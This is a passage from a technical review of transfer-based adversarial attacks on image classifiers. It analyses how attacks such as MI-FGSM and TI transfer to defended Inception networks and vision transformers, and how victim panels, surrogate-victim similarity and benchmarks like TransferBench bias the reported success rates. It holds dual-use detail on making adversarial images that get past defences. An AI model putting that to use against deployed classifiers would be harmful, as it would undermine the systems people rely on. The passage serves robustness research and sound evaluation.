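|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% | 10.9% | 4.8% |
| I-FGSM | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 7.5% | 6.4% | 4.1% |
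| MI-FGSM | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 15.1% | 15.2% | 7.8% |

The 1,000 images came from the ImageNet validation set, not from the competition, and all seven networks classified them correctly before the attack.

MI-FGSM has the highest rate in every column, so it ranks first however the columns are weighted. When attacks are closer, the mix of victims has a large effect on the ranking. Using one ordinary network as the surrogate leaves three ordinary and three defended victims, so the defended networks make up half of an unweighted mean.

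### Why later attacks succeeded

The table shows that extra attack steps alone are not enough to defeat these defended networks, so having trained on only single-step adversarial images does not fully explain why they fell. I-FGSM takes ten steps and does worse than single-step FGSM on all six victims. It fits the surrogate so closely that its images transfer poorly to other models, as Tramèr and colleagues had counted on.

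Adding momentum to I-FGSM, which gives MI-FGSM, roughly doubles its success rates on the defended networks in the table. Dong and colleagues compared the direction of each step with that of the step before and found that it varied less with momentum. They argue that a steadier path is less likely to get stuck in peculiarities of the surrogate. When they used six of the seven networks together as surrogates and held out Inc-v3ens3 as the victim, MI-FGSM succeeded 37.6% of the time.

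Ensemble adversarial training had not prepared the networks for images like these, which are made in many steps and transfer well. In the theorem's terms, the new attacks probably made the discrepancy large, though nobody appears to have measured it.

The defence became less effective as attacks improved. By 2019, the TI and DI attacks, combined and run on the four ordinary networks together, fooled Inc-v3ens3 84.8% of the time, Inc-v3ens4 82.7% and IncRes-v2ens 78.0%. A later version of *Ensemble Adversarial Training* includes a note on attacks that Wu and others published in 2020. These produced error rates of at least 78% on every network in the original comparison. IncRes-v2ens was 22% accurate against them, compared with 73% against the strongest of the 2017 attacks. According to the note, the training still improves robustness against the new attacks, but the remaining accuracy is much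 lower.

The fall in accuracy from 73% to 22% makes a success on IncRes-v2ens weaker evidence of an attack's strength than it was in 2017, when the model was one of the strongest available defences. A success now shows that an attack can beat a defence with known weaknesses, but it gives little indication of how the attack would perform on networks trained against multi-step attacks such as PGD.

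### How the victims shaped TI

The 2019 result comes from Dong, Pang and colleagues, in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They designed TI to get past defended models. Heat maps of the areas that most influenced each network's decision suggested that ordinary networks rely on similar parts of a picture, while defended ones rely on different parts. The paper illustrates this with examples but does not measure it over many pictures, so it is a plausible motivation rather than an established cause.

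Their remedy was to look for a perturbation that works on many shifted copies of the picture at once:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J\big(T_{ij}(x^{adv}), y\big) \quad \text{within the budget}$$

Here $T_{ij}$ shifts the picture by $i$ and $j$ pixels, $J$ is the surrogate's loss, and larger shifts get smaller weights $w_{ij}$. With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction there are $15 \times 15 = 225$ copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. But a CNN responds almost identically to a slightly shifted picture. The gradient for a shifted copy is therefore close to the original gradient, and the weighted sum reduces to a blur of that one gradient:

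$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)$$

The grid of weights $W$ is called the kernel, the asterisk stands for blurring, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Blurring adds little computation and makes the perturbations smoother.

Dong and colleagues used the competition's 1,000 images to test TI on eight defended victims. Three were the networks of Tramèr and colleagues, and three were the top three defences in the competition. The last two cleaned the image before classification, one with JPEG compression and the other with a smoothing method called total variance minimisation.

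At least five of the panel's eight models contained a network by Tramèr and colleagues. HGD, the winning defence, used two of these networks among its four classifiers, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). The runner-up put random resizing and padding in front of IncRes-v2ens. Results on the eight models therefore provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

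Dong and colleagues also used victims to choose the attack's main setting, the kernel size. They tried kernels from 1×1 to 21×21 on five of the eight defences and found that success levelled off at about 15×15. They then used that size for the main results, which included the same five defences, so those five served as development victims. For undefended victims they used a smaller 7×7 kernel, reasoning that such networks rely on similar image regions. An attacker following this recipe would need to know whether the victim was defended.

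TI worked well against the defences it was meant to attack. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding TI to MI-FGSM raised the average success rate on the eight defences from 14.5% to 29.5%, and the rate rose on each one.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, in which TI helped against DiffPure but hurt against Swin, gives a broader picture. The averages for ordinary and defended victims also move in opposite directions:

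| Victims | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with TI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 ordinary networks, without the surrogate | 34.3% | 31.1% |
| 5 defences | 31.5% | 37.7% |

TI improves the overall mean when defences make up more than about 34% of the weight. They make up 42% in the benchmark and 50% in the Inception panel. If these averages applied to both, an author using either panel would recommend TI, while one who tested only ordinary networks would reject it.

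The division between ordinary and defended victims has exceptions, however. TI slightly raises the rates on Inception-v3 and ViT, which are ordinary victims, and slightly lowers the rate on NRP, which is a defence. DiffPure alone accounts for 62% of the total gain on defences. The benchmark has only one row for TI, so it presumably used the same kernel for every victim. If that was the larger kernel, part of the loss on Swin may be due to the kernel size rather than to TI itself. Even so, a single version of TI could not be the best choice for both groups, which is why its designers used two.

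### What survives of the panel

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many papers use the Inception panel, so the evidence that it lasted consists of examples. The 2023 evaluation of Token Gradient Regularization, an attack made for vision transformers, still included Inception-family networks among the victims. *Latent Transfer Attack*, from March 2026, tests five defences as well as ordinary networks. For the adversarially trained defences, it uses what it calls "the commonly adopted ensemble/adv-trained setting". Another of the five is HGD, which won the 2017 competition.

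The benchmark by Wang and colleagues does not use the full panel, but it keeps Inception-v3, HGD and the competition's 1,000 images. The images are 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of Inception networks, so Wang and colleagues shrink them to 224 × 224 for their own models. They also use the same attack budget, number of steps and step size as the 2019 TI paper, and describe this as common practice.

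The two 2026 papers include the old victims alongside newer ones. This is an improvement because readers can ignore the old columns, but the old victims still affect a published average. The newer selections can also become habits. *Latent Transfer Attack* uses the same five types of defence as the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

No study seems to have tested why the panel lasted, but convenience explains much of it. The ordinary Inception networks were available in a public library, Tramèr and colleagues released IncRes-v2ens, and the competition images were easy to download. Dong and colleagues published their code and said they hoped others would use their attacks as a benchmark. After a few papers had reported results on the same victims, anyone who changed the victims had to rerun all the earlier attacks for comparison.

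### Is the panel worth keeping?

The usual argument for keeping the panel is that new results can be compared with old tables. The two papers by Dong and colleagues allow a direct test of this. Both ran FGSM and MI-FGSM from the same four types of surrogate on the three defended networks, at the same budget. MI-FGSM also had the same number of steps and the same momentum setting. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the rates were:

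| Victim | FGSM, 2017 | FGSM, 2019 | MI-FGSM, 2017 | MI-FGSM, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | 11.3% | 15.6% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 10.9% | 14.7% | 15.2% | 17.4% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 4.8% | 7.0% | 7.8% | 9.5% |

The 2019 rate is higher in all 24 such pairs across the four surrogates, by 3.4 points on average. Someone who compared the 2019 figure for FGSM on Inc-v3ens3 with the 2017 figure for MI-FGSM would conclude that FGSM was the better attack, although MI-FGSM outperformed FGSM in both papers.

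The most likely cause of the higher FGSM rates in 2019 is the choice of images. The 2017 tests used only images that all seven networks classified correctly, while the 2019 tests used the whole competition set. IncRes-v2ens misclassifies about 2.1% of the clean competition images, which is close to the rise of 2.2 to 2.8 points in its FGSM rates. The other two victims show larger rises, so the images may also differ in how easy they are to attack.

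Published rates are therefore comparable only if the images, the denominator and the settings match as well as the victims, which in practice means running the older attacks again. The order of these two attacks does carry over, and is the same in all 24 comparisons between them. Old tables are also useful for checking an implementation. If a new run of MI-FGSM on Inc-v3ens3 gave 3%, the code would probably be wrong.

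A shared panel can't make up for missing baselines. Wang and colleagues found that several later gradient-based attacks did worse than the older VMI-FGSM, which averages 52.7% in their benchmark, compared with 36.3% for AI-FGTM and 39.9% for AdaMSI-FGM. They blame unfair comparisons that leave out relevant competitors.

The other argument for the panel, that it needs little compute, is weak for ordinary networks because adding more of them takes little extra compute. With 1,000 images, each extra victim needs 1,000 classifications. Making the images with a ten-step attack takes 10,000 gradient computations on the surrogate, each of which needs more compute than a classification by a network of similar size. Attacks that average over many altered copies need several times more. Testing six more ordinary victims would therefore take less compute than making the images once. The argument is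 stronger for defences such as DiffPure, which runs a diffusion model on every image.

The strongest reason to report the old victims is continuity with earlier papers. A separate block of columns, left out of the main average, is enough for this and would let readers check reproduced baselines without giving half the weight to three closely related networks from 2017. A paper that makes claims about current models also needs to test on other victims.

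## Victims that resemble the surrogate

When Inception-v3 is the surrogate, five of the other six networks in the Inception panel are also Inception networks, and two of those five have the same architecture as the surrogate. A high transfer rate on such victims may be due more to this similarity than to the attack. Related victims also tend to give similar results, so a panel of them provides less evidence than a panel of the same number of unrelated victims.

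### Why related models share adversarial images

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explained transfer by comparing gradients. Write $g$ for the gradient of the victim's loss at the original picture, a list of how fast the loss rises with each colour value, and $\hat g$ for the surrogate's gradient at the same picture. A small change $\delta$ raises the victim's loss by about

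$$\Delta L_v \approx \delta^\top g$$

The attacker cannot see $g$ and so chooses the change that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change to $\epsilon$, the best choice is a step of full length along the surrogate's gradient, $\delta = \epsilon\,\hat g/\|\hat g\|_2$. Putting this into the first formula gives

$$\Delta L_v \approx \epsilon\,\|g\|_2\,R, \qquad R = \frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2\,\|g\|_2}$$

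The quantity $R$, called gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An attacker with full access to the victim would step along $g$ itself and increase the loss by $\epsilon\,\|g\|_2$. An alignment of 0.3 therefore means that the transfer attack achieves 30% of this white-box increase.

Most image attacks instead cap the change to each colour value at $\epsilon$, and the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of $\hat g$. Let $a$ be the share of the victim's gradient, by absolute size, on colour values where its sign matches that of $\hat g$. The attack achieves a fraction $2a-1$ of the white-box increase. For example, if $a$ is 60%, it achieves 20% of that increase.

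The formula also shows why a high transfer rate doesn't prove that two models are alike. The increase in loss is the product of the budget, the size of the victim's gradient and the alignment, so a large budget or a very sensitive victim can make up for poor alignment. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* adds that a budget of 16/255 may damage the picture enough to cause errors even on networks that share no particular weakness. Its main tests of shared weakness therefore use 4/255.

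Gradients give the attack a direction, but whether the label changes depends on how far away the victim's decision boundary is. Suppose that in this direction the surrogate's boundary is 4 steps from the image and the victim's is 6. An image moved 5 steps fools only the surrogate, while one moved 8 steps fools both. The closer the two boundaries are, the fewer images fall between them. Demontis and colleagues therefore recommend attacks that use the whole budget over attacks that stop just past the surrogate's boundary.

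They tested their account on pictures of handwritten eights and nines. Each of ten repetitions used 5,900 pictures to train the victims, a separate 5,900 to train the surrogates and 1,000 for testing. The models ranged from linear classifiers to random forests and small neural networks with two hidden layers. Surrogate-victim pairs with better-aligned gradients produced more similar perturbations, and their transfer attacks came closer to causing as many errors as a white-box attack on the same victim. Both correlations were statistically significant, and a second experiment on Android malware confirmed the main findings.

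Demontis and colleagues found that, besides alignment, transfer depended on how much a surrogate's loss on a given image varied when they retrained it on a different sample of data. The loss of simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates varied less, and attacks on them generally transferred better because those attacks were less likely to exploit a quirk of one training run.

These models are far smaller than an ImageNet classifier, and the derivation assumes that the loss rises linearly. The assumption is weakest for attacks that take many steps, since the gradients can change direction between steps. It also implies that a transfer attack can never beat a white-box attack, but other researchers have seen that happen, probably because a smoother surrogate can lead the attacker to a better solution. Alignment is best treated as a first estimate of resemblance that takes little compute.

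*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) computes the average alignment between each pair of object detectors in a pool. It then builds a set of surrogates by repeatedly adding the detector that is least similar to its closest match in the set. An evaluator could use the same alignment scores to find victims that nearly duplicate the surrogate.

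### Ways of being related

A family name identifies only one kind of resemblance. Two models can have any of the following in common, and often several at once:

| Shared feature | Example pair |
|---|---|
| Architecture | VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ in depth |
| Training data and labels | ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, both trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes |
| Training recipe | A ResNet-50 and a Swin-B, both adversarially trained |
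| Distillation | The distilled version of DeiT-B and the RegNet whose outputs it learned to reproduce |
| Weights | A VGG-16 and a spiking network made by converting it |

The closest architectural match to a surrogate is a second copy of the same design, trained from different starting weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compared two such copies of Inception-v3, a third Inception-v3 with a different activation function, and an Inception-v4. The comparison shows how transfer changes as the architectures become less alike, but all four models are Inception networks.

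A victim's training can affect transfer more than its architecture does. In the first results on the Inception panel, images made on Inception-v3 with MI-FGSM fooled a ResNet-v2 more than twice as often as they fooled Inc-v3ens3, which has the same architecture as the surrogate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports the same pattern for newer networks, where transfer can be weak between an ordinary and a robust model of the same architecture and stronger between robust models of different architectures.

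A robust victim can closely resemble the surrogate and still have a low transfer rate, because it resists every attack. The same paper therefore divides the transfer rate by the white-box rate on that victim. Suppose a robust victim misclassifies 20% of transferred images and 40% of images made by attacking it directly, while an ordinary victim misclassifies 50% and 100%. Both have a ratio of 0.5, although their transfer rates differ by 30 points. This ratio is the practical counterpart of $R$, which also compares a transfer attack with a white-box attack on the same victim.

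Defended systems often share weights, since several defences may clean the picture for the same classifier, but shared weights alone do not guarantee transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* kept the classifier fixed and changed only the component that cleans the picture. Few images transferred when the surrogate used a weak cleaning method and the victim used a stronger one based on a diffusion model. Shared weights are therefore a reason to suspect dependence between surrogate and victim, but the amount has to be measured.

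### Evidence on architecture

VGG-16 and VGG-19 give a clear early example. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) reports how often perturbations made on each of five networks fooled the others:

| Surrogate | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.62%* | 82.99% | 41.26% | 36.73% |
| VGG-19 | 83.40% | 92.53%* | 39.78% | 35.36% |
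| AlexNet | 60.43% | 58.66% | 54.77% | 47.02% |
| GoogLeNet | 50.51% | 48.79% | 75.47%* | 34.94% |
| ResNet-152 | 55.05% | 55.12% | 42.43% | 80.47%* |

The asterisks mark the white-box entries. Perturbations made on VGG-16 had a fooling rate 46 points higher on VGG-19 than on ResNet-152, partly because ResNet-152 is harder to fool from every surrogate. A fairer comparison keeps the victim fixed and varies the surrogate. With VGG-19 as the victim, the three surrogates from outside the VGG family had an average fooling rate of 54.2%, about 29 points lower than VGG-16's. With VGG-16 as the victim, the corresponding gap was 28 points.

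*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) uses two groups of networks, one with VGG-16 and VGG-19 and the other with Inception-v3, Xception and Inception-ResNet-v2. It also uses an ensemble of each group as a surrogate. The attacks were FGSM, its iterative version and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small successful change. The study capped the change to each colour value and used SSIM, a measure of how similar two pictures look, in the final evaluation. The groups are useful for comparing transfer within and between families, but the VGG ensemble includes both VGG networks, which leaves no unseen VGG victim to test it on.

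Resemblance is also only part of the explanation for a high transfer rate. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that adversarial images made on VGG networks transferred better than those from any other source. Images from VGG-16 often fooled Inception-v2, but images from Inception-v2 fooled VGG much less often. Averaging the two directions would hide this difference. The paper suggests that later networks may share VGG's plain convolutional design, while their special features might confine transfer to their own families.

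Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, made a much broader comparison, though it does average over both directions. They took 69 ImageNet networks from timm, ran PGD with 50 steps at a budget of 8/255 on 5,000 validation images, and gave every pair a similarity score:

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\log\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\ \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}}\Big(\mathbf{1}[A(x_B)\neq y]+\mathbf{1}[B(x_A)\neq y]\Big)\right\}$$

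Here $x_A$ is the adversarial image made on network $A$, and $X_{AB}$ contains only images that both networks classify correctly before the attack. The sum gives the mean of the two transfer rates as a percentage, and the small constant $\varepsilon_s$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Rates of 60% and 20% produce the same score as two rates of 40%.

The score is a transfer rate, so it cannot explain why attacks transfer. Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 architectural components and trained a regression model to predict the score from the differences between them. The basic type of network, such as CNN or transformer, mattered most. The design of the first layer and the input resolution mattered about as much as normalisation, activation functions and attention layers. But components often occur together, so a regression on 69 networks cannot cleanly separate their effects.

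They also grouped the networks by similarity into ten clusters, including these four:

| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| 1 | ViT-S/16, DeiT-S, DeiT-B, ResMLP-S24, gMLP-S |
| 2 | Swin-T, Twins-SVT-S, ConvNeXt-T, ResMLP-B24 |
| 6 | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50, Wide ResNet-50, ResNet-V2-101, Xception-65 |
| 9 | ViT-B/32, RegNetX-320, HRNet-W32, ResNet-101-C |

If the surrogate is ResNet-50, a panel of ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50 and Wide ResNet-50 would come entirely from the surrogate's own cluster, cluster 6. Names don't reliably indicate which models are similar or which differ. ConvNeXt-T is a CNN but falls in the same cluster as the transformer Swin-T. ViT-B/32 is a transformer but falls in a cluster dominated by CNNs, although its name differs from that of ViT-S/16 only in model size and patch size. The two ResMLP networks, which use neither convolution nor attention, fall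 in different clusters.

The scores do not seem to depend much on PGD, since those computed with MI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM and other attacks correlated highly with the originals. The selection of networks limits the findings more. To isolate the effect of architecture, Hwang and colleagues kept only models with an accuracy between 79% and 83%, and excluded those trained by distillation or on extra data. Two networks from different clusters may therefore still resemble each other if one was distilled from the other.

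### Shared data and labels

All 69 networks learned the same 1,000 classes from ImageNet. In most panels, the victims also share their training dataset and classes with the surrogate, so the effect of this overlap can't be seen in the results. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) examined the problem for universal attacks, which use one perturbation for many pictures. They found that existing methods benefit from knowing the victim's training dataset and number of classes, information that a strict black-box attacker would not have. According to their experiments, using this information leads researchers to overestimate transfer, and they propose an evaluation framework that withholds it.

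Training the surrogate and victim on separate images does not remove the advantage. Demontis and colleagues trained their surrogates on none of the victims' images, but they used the same two digits from the same collection. Attacks from surrogates trained on only a fifth of the available images transferred about as well as attacks from surrogates trained on all of them. A small sample from the same collection was enough in that experiment, so testing transfer to a victim trained on unfamiliar data requires images from a different source.

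The label set can also affect what counts as a success. ImageNet distinguishes more than a hundred breeds of dog. An untargeted attack that changes the prediction from one breed to another succeeds against an ImageNet victim, but a commercial classifier that only reports "dog" would still be right. Evaluating on a victim with different labels therefore requires a rule for matching them to the surrogate's, and part of any drop in the transfer rate will come from that rule.

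### TransferBench

The most direct test of same-family evaluation comes from Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *TransferBench*. They studied attacks that combine several surrogates and then send a few queries to the victim. In a typical version, the attacker gives surrogate $f_j$ the weight $w_j$ and looks for

$$x(w)\in\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\leq\epsilon}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,L\big(f_j(x'),y\big)$$

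The attacker sends the resulting image to the victim, uses the output to adjust the weights and tries again. These methods query the victim, so they are not pure transfer attacks. The benchmark compares them with methods that never use the victim's output to improve the image, which shows how much of their success comes from transfer alone.

Brau and colleagues focused on eight attacks published from 2019 to 2025. Six of the attacks used three or four surrogates, one used ten and one used twenty. They found that the original evaluations used surrogates that favoured the attacks and victims that were weak, and did not establish whether the queries helped.

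They addressed these weaknesses with three types of setting:

- In the homogeneous setting, the surrogates come from the victim's own family.
- In the heterogeneous setting, they come from other families.
- In the robust homogeneous setting, the surrogates are again related to the victim, but the victim is robust.

Each type appears on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Brau and colleagues list 16 scenarios on the project's website, but there are 17 settings in the paper's abstract. The benchmark includes 15 attacks and 11 victims, eight of them used for ImageNet. All attacks have the same query limit, and the benchmark reports each one's success rate and average number of queries per success.

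Attacks succeeded often when the surrogate was related to the victim, and much less often when it came from another family. Brau and colleagues conclude that similarity between surrogate and victim, rather than attack design, accounts for most of the gains in earlier work. Robust victims remained hard to attack, even with related surrogates.

The simplest baseline was a naive average, which gives every surrogate the same weight. Adjusting the weights based on the victim's responses never improved on it. An attacker did better by keeping the weights equal and using queries only to check whether an image fooled the victim. Brau and colleagues report that the published methods did worse than the baselines in all scenarios. Without such a baseline, an evaluator could credit the weight adjustment for a result that the surrogates would have produced anyway.

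The conclusion about similarity needs some care, because replacing related surrogates with unrelated ones can also change how well the surrogates transfer in general. VGG networks, for example, are good surrogates even for victims outside their family. A stricter experiment would test each set of surrogates on victims from its own family and from the other families. The gain from resemblance would then be the difference that remains after allowing for strong surrogates and weak victims, as in the VGG-19 calculation above. The finding about baselines does not have this problem, because each scenario compares the methods on the same surrogates and victims.

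### Why eight relatives are not eight tests

Suppose a study compares two attacks on eight victims, and the first attack leads on all of them. If the victims are close relatives, the eight leads may have one common cause. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview eight members of one household, and the formula they use applies here too:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

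The number of victims is $n$, and $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the number of independent victims that would give an equally precise mean. The lead on each victim is the sum of the average lead over all the models that the claim covers, an effect shared by the victim's family, and an effect specific to that victim. The family effect's share of the total variance is $\rho$, which is also the correlation between the leads on two members of the same family.

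The formula follows from the variance of a mean. If every lead has variance $\sigma^2$ and every two leads have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}$$

With eight victims and a correlation of 0.7, $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is $8/5.9$, or about 1.4. With a correlation of 0.2, it is $8/2.4$, or about 3.3. Both correlations are hypothetical. The formula assumes that the leads vary equally, that all pairs have the same correlation and that the mean weights every victim equally. If the correlations differ between pairs, their average can replace $\rho$ if the other two assumptions hold.

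The next table applies this version to panels of eight, with invented correlations of 0.7 within a family and 0.2 between families. The last column gives the standard error, which is how far the panel's mean would typically be from the true average if leads on individual victims had a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Panel of eight | Effective number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One family | 1.4 | 8.6 points |
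| Two families of four | 2.1 | 7.0 points |
| Four families of two | 2.8 | 6.0 points |
| Eight families of one | 3.3 | 5.5 points |
| Eight independent victims | 8.0 | 3.5 points |

A 5-point lead would exceed the standard error if the victims were independent, but would be well below it for eight members of one family. Adding more members of the same family hardly helps, because the effective number of victims can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 1.43 at a correlation of 0.7. Under the same assumptions, four victims from four families are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and adding a second member of each family raises the total only to 2.8.

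Testing more images makes the measured transfer rate on each victim more precise but does not remove the family effect. A reader also cannot detect the effect from the spread of the results, because victims from the same family give similar results even when the whole family is unusual. Someone who compared LinBP and SGM only on the CNNs of Yu and colleagues would have seen consistent results and drawn the wrong conclusion about transformers.

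To estimate the correlations, a researcher would need results for many pairs of attacks on the same victims, preferably attacks that are not variants of one method. Similarity scores such as those of Hwang and colleagues are a reasonable starting point for choosing victims, but they are not values of $\rho$, because two networks can share many adversarial images and still favour different attacks.

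### When the attacker knows the victim's family

Real attackers, however, may know what kind of model they face. A company may name its architecture in a technical report or build its product on a popular public network. Maho (2023), in *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack*, describes transfer attacks as relying on a public model similar enough to the target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* raises the related concern that the general method behind a private defence is often public, so an attacker may be able to download another implementation of it.

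Results on victims from the surrogate's family are valid evidence about an attacker who knows the victim's family. They can show, for example, how often an attacker succeeds when he or she knows that the victim is a ResNet, and a defender has good reason to want that figure. The effective number of victims also depends on the claim. If the claim covers only ResNets, the effect common to ResNets is part of what the study is trying to measure rather than a source of error. Eight ResNets can then count as nearly eight tests, unless they are related in some further way, such as sharing weights.

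The narrower claim must still specify what the attacker knows. Demontis and colleagues divide this knowledge into the training data, the form of the input, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker who has read that a service uses a ResNet knows something about the algorithm but may know nothing about the data. If the surrogate and victim in an experiment are both ResNets trained on ImageNet, the experiment assumes knowledge of both, so the measured success rate is probably higher than this attacker would achieve.

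Same-family results are also a poor guide to how well an attack works when the attacker guesses the victim's family wrongly. In the VGG experiment, perturbations made on VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 83% of the time and the three victims outside the family 44% of the time on average. If an attacker were equally likely to face a victim inside or outside the family, the expected success rate would be about 63%. Readers can redo this calculation for other odds only if the study reports results for related and unrelated victims separately.

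## Vision transformers, newer networks and retrained weights

Most transfer attacks start from a convolutional surrogate, often ResNet-50, so a transformer victim is the usual test of how well an attack works when the attacker guesses the victim's family wrongly. Older attacks succeed far less often on transformers than on other CNNs. It is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from the architecture, because the networks compared usually also differ in size and training.

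### How transformers process a picture

A ViT with 16-pixel patches splits a 224 × 224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and converts each one into a list of numbers with one matrix multiplication. It can relate distant patches in its first attention layer, whereas a CNN needs several layers to combine distant regions. A CNN's early layers respond to a small pattern in nearly the same way wherever it appears, but a ViT's response depends on where the pattern falls within a patch and whether it crosses into the next one.

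These differences may explain weak transfer, since a perturbation fitted to small sliding filters could have little effect on sums computed over whole patches. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Yu and colleagues attribute the low rates on transformers to self-attention, but they compared complete networks, which differ in many other ways.

There is better evidence that ordinary transformers are not inherently robust. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) attacked three ImageNet ViTs with full access to the models. PGD reduced the accuracy of all three to 0%, as it did for two ResNets. When attacks transfer poorly to a ViT, the ViT therefore still has weaknesses that the attacker failed to find using another network.

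### The measurements of 2021

Mahmood and colleagues also made an early systematic comparison of transfer between ViTs and CNNs. On ImageNet they used three ViTs, two ResNets and two Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNet-style CNNs trained first on a much larger image collection and then on ImageNet. For every pair, they took 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly. They ran FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM on one network, with a budget of about 16/255, and reported the highest of the three transfer rates on the other.

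The table shows four of the seven surrogates, one to a column. The numbers in brackets are input sizes in pixels.

| Victim | From ResNet-50 | From BiT-50x1 | From ViT-B/16 | From ViT-L/16 (224) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 24.7% | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 86.7% | 18.7% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| BiT-50x1 | 55.3% | – | 40.8% | 40.0% |
| BiT-152x4 | 24.4% | 24.9% | 27.4% | 26.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 23.8% | 9.8% | – | 90.9% |
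| ViT-L/16 (224) | 18.8% | 8.4% | 89.1% | – |
| ViT-L/16 (512) | 24.7% | 11.8% | 39.6% | 64.5% |

Adversarial images made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 86.7% of the time but ViT-B/16 only 23.8% of the time. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that transfer is generally low between ViTs, BiT models and ResNets, and high within each group, though they noted exceptions such as the two BiT models.

The BiT results make it hard to attribute poor transfer to the transformer design alone. Images made on ResNet-50 did about as badly on BiT-152x4, which is also a CNN, as on ViT-B/16. Images made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 44.0% of the time, compared with 24.7% for images made on BiT-50x1, another CNN. The BiT models differ from the ResNets in training data and design details, and BiT-152x4 is also much larger, so the table cannot show which difference mattered.

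Reporting the best of three attacks also favours the attacker, who could not know in advance which would work best on an unseen victim. But all three attacks date from 2017 or earlier, and newer ones do much better.

### The gap in 2026

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues has more recent results, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. MEF, one of the attacks in this table, searches for a perturbation that still works when it is changed slightly. OPS computes gradients over many transformed and randomly disturbed copies of the image.

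| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 80.8% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.3% |

The gap in success rate between VGG-16 and ViT is 43 points for MI-FGSM, 27 for MEF and 8 for OPS. Most attacks still have a gap closer to MI-FGSM's than to OPS's. Across the benchmark's 27 gradient-based attacks, the median success rate is 70.8% on VGG-16 and 18.9% on ViT. Only MEF and PGN, the second-best attack in that group, exceed 50% on ViT.

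The gap in percentage points has nearly closed for OPS, but partly because its success rate on VGG-16 cannot go much higher. Counting successes per failure avoids this ceiling. MI-FGSM has 1.4 successes per failure on VGG-16 and 0.17 on ViT, a ratio of about 8. The ratio is about 9 for MEF and between 8 and 9 for OPS, though the OPS figure is imprecise because it depends on only 12 failures among 1,000 images on VGG-16. There is no sign that ViT has become easier to attack relative to VGG-16. The newer attacks are much stronger against both networks, and a smaller budget would probably restore much of the gap.

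The 90.6% is still what matters to someone defending a ViT, but the ratio matters to an evaluator because it suggests the ViT column still measures something the VGG-16 column does not.

Extra computation has a similar effect. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) varied the number of transformed copies its attack uses at each step, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. Going from one copy to 50 raised the success rate from 38.9% to 69.7% on ViT and from 85.5% to 98.2% on Inception-v3, which narrowed the gap between them from 47 points to 29. But the extra copies removed about seven eighths of the failures on Inception-v3 and only half of those on ViT. Most of the gain on ViT came from the first ten copies, which raised the rate to 63.7%.

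VGG-16 also makes the gap look larger than a typical CNN would, because it is easy to fool from many surrogates. Replacing it with Inception-v3 reduces the MI-FGSM gap from 43 points to 23. The benchmark's ten attacks designed for transformers use a ViT as the surrogate, yet all ten fooled VGG-16 more often than they fooled PiT, which is also a transformer. TGR, for example, scored 80.3% on VGG-16 and 61.3% on PiT.

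### Differences between transformers

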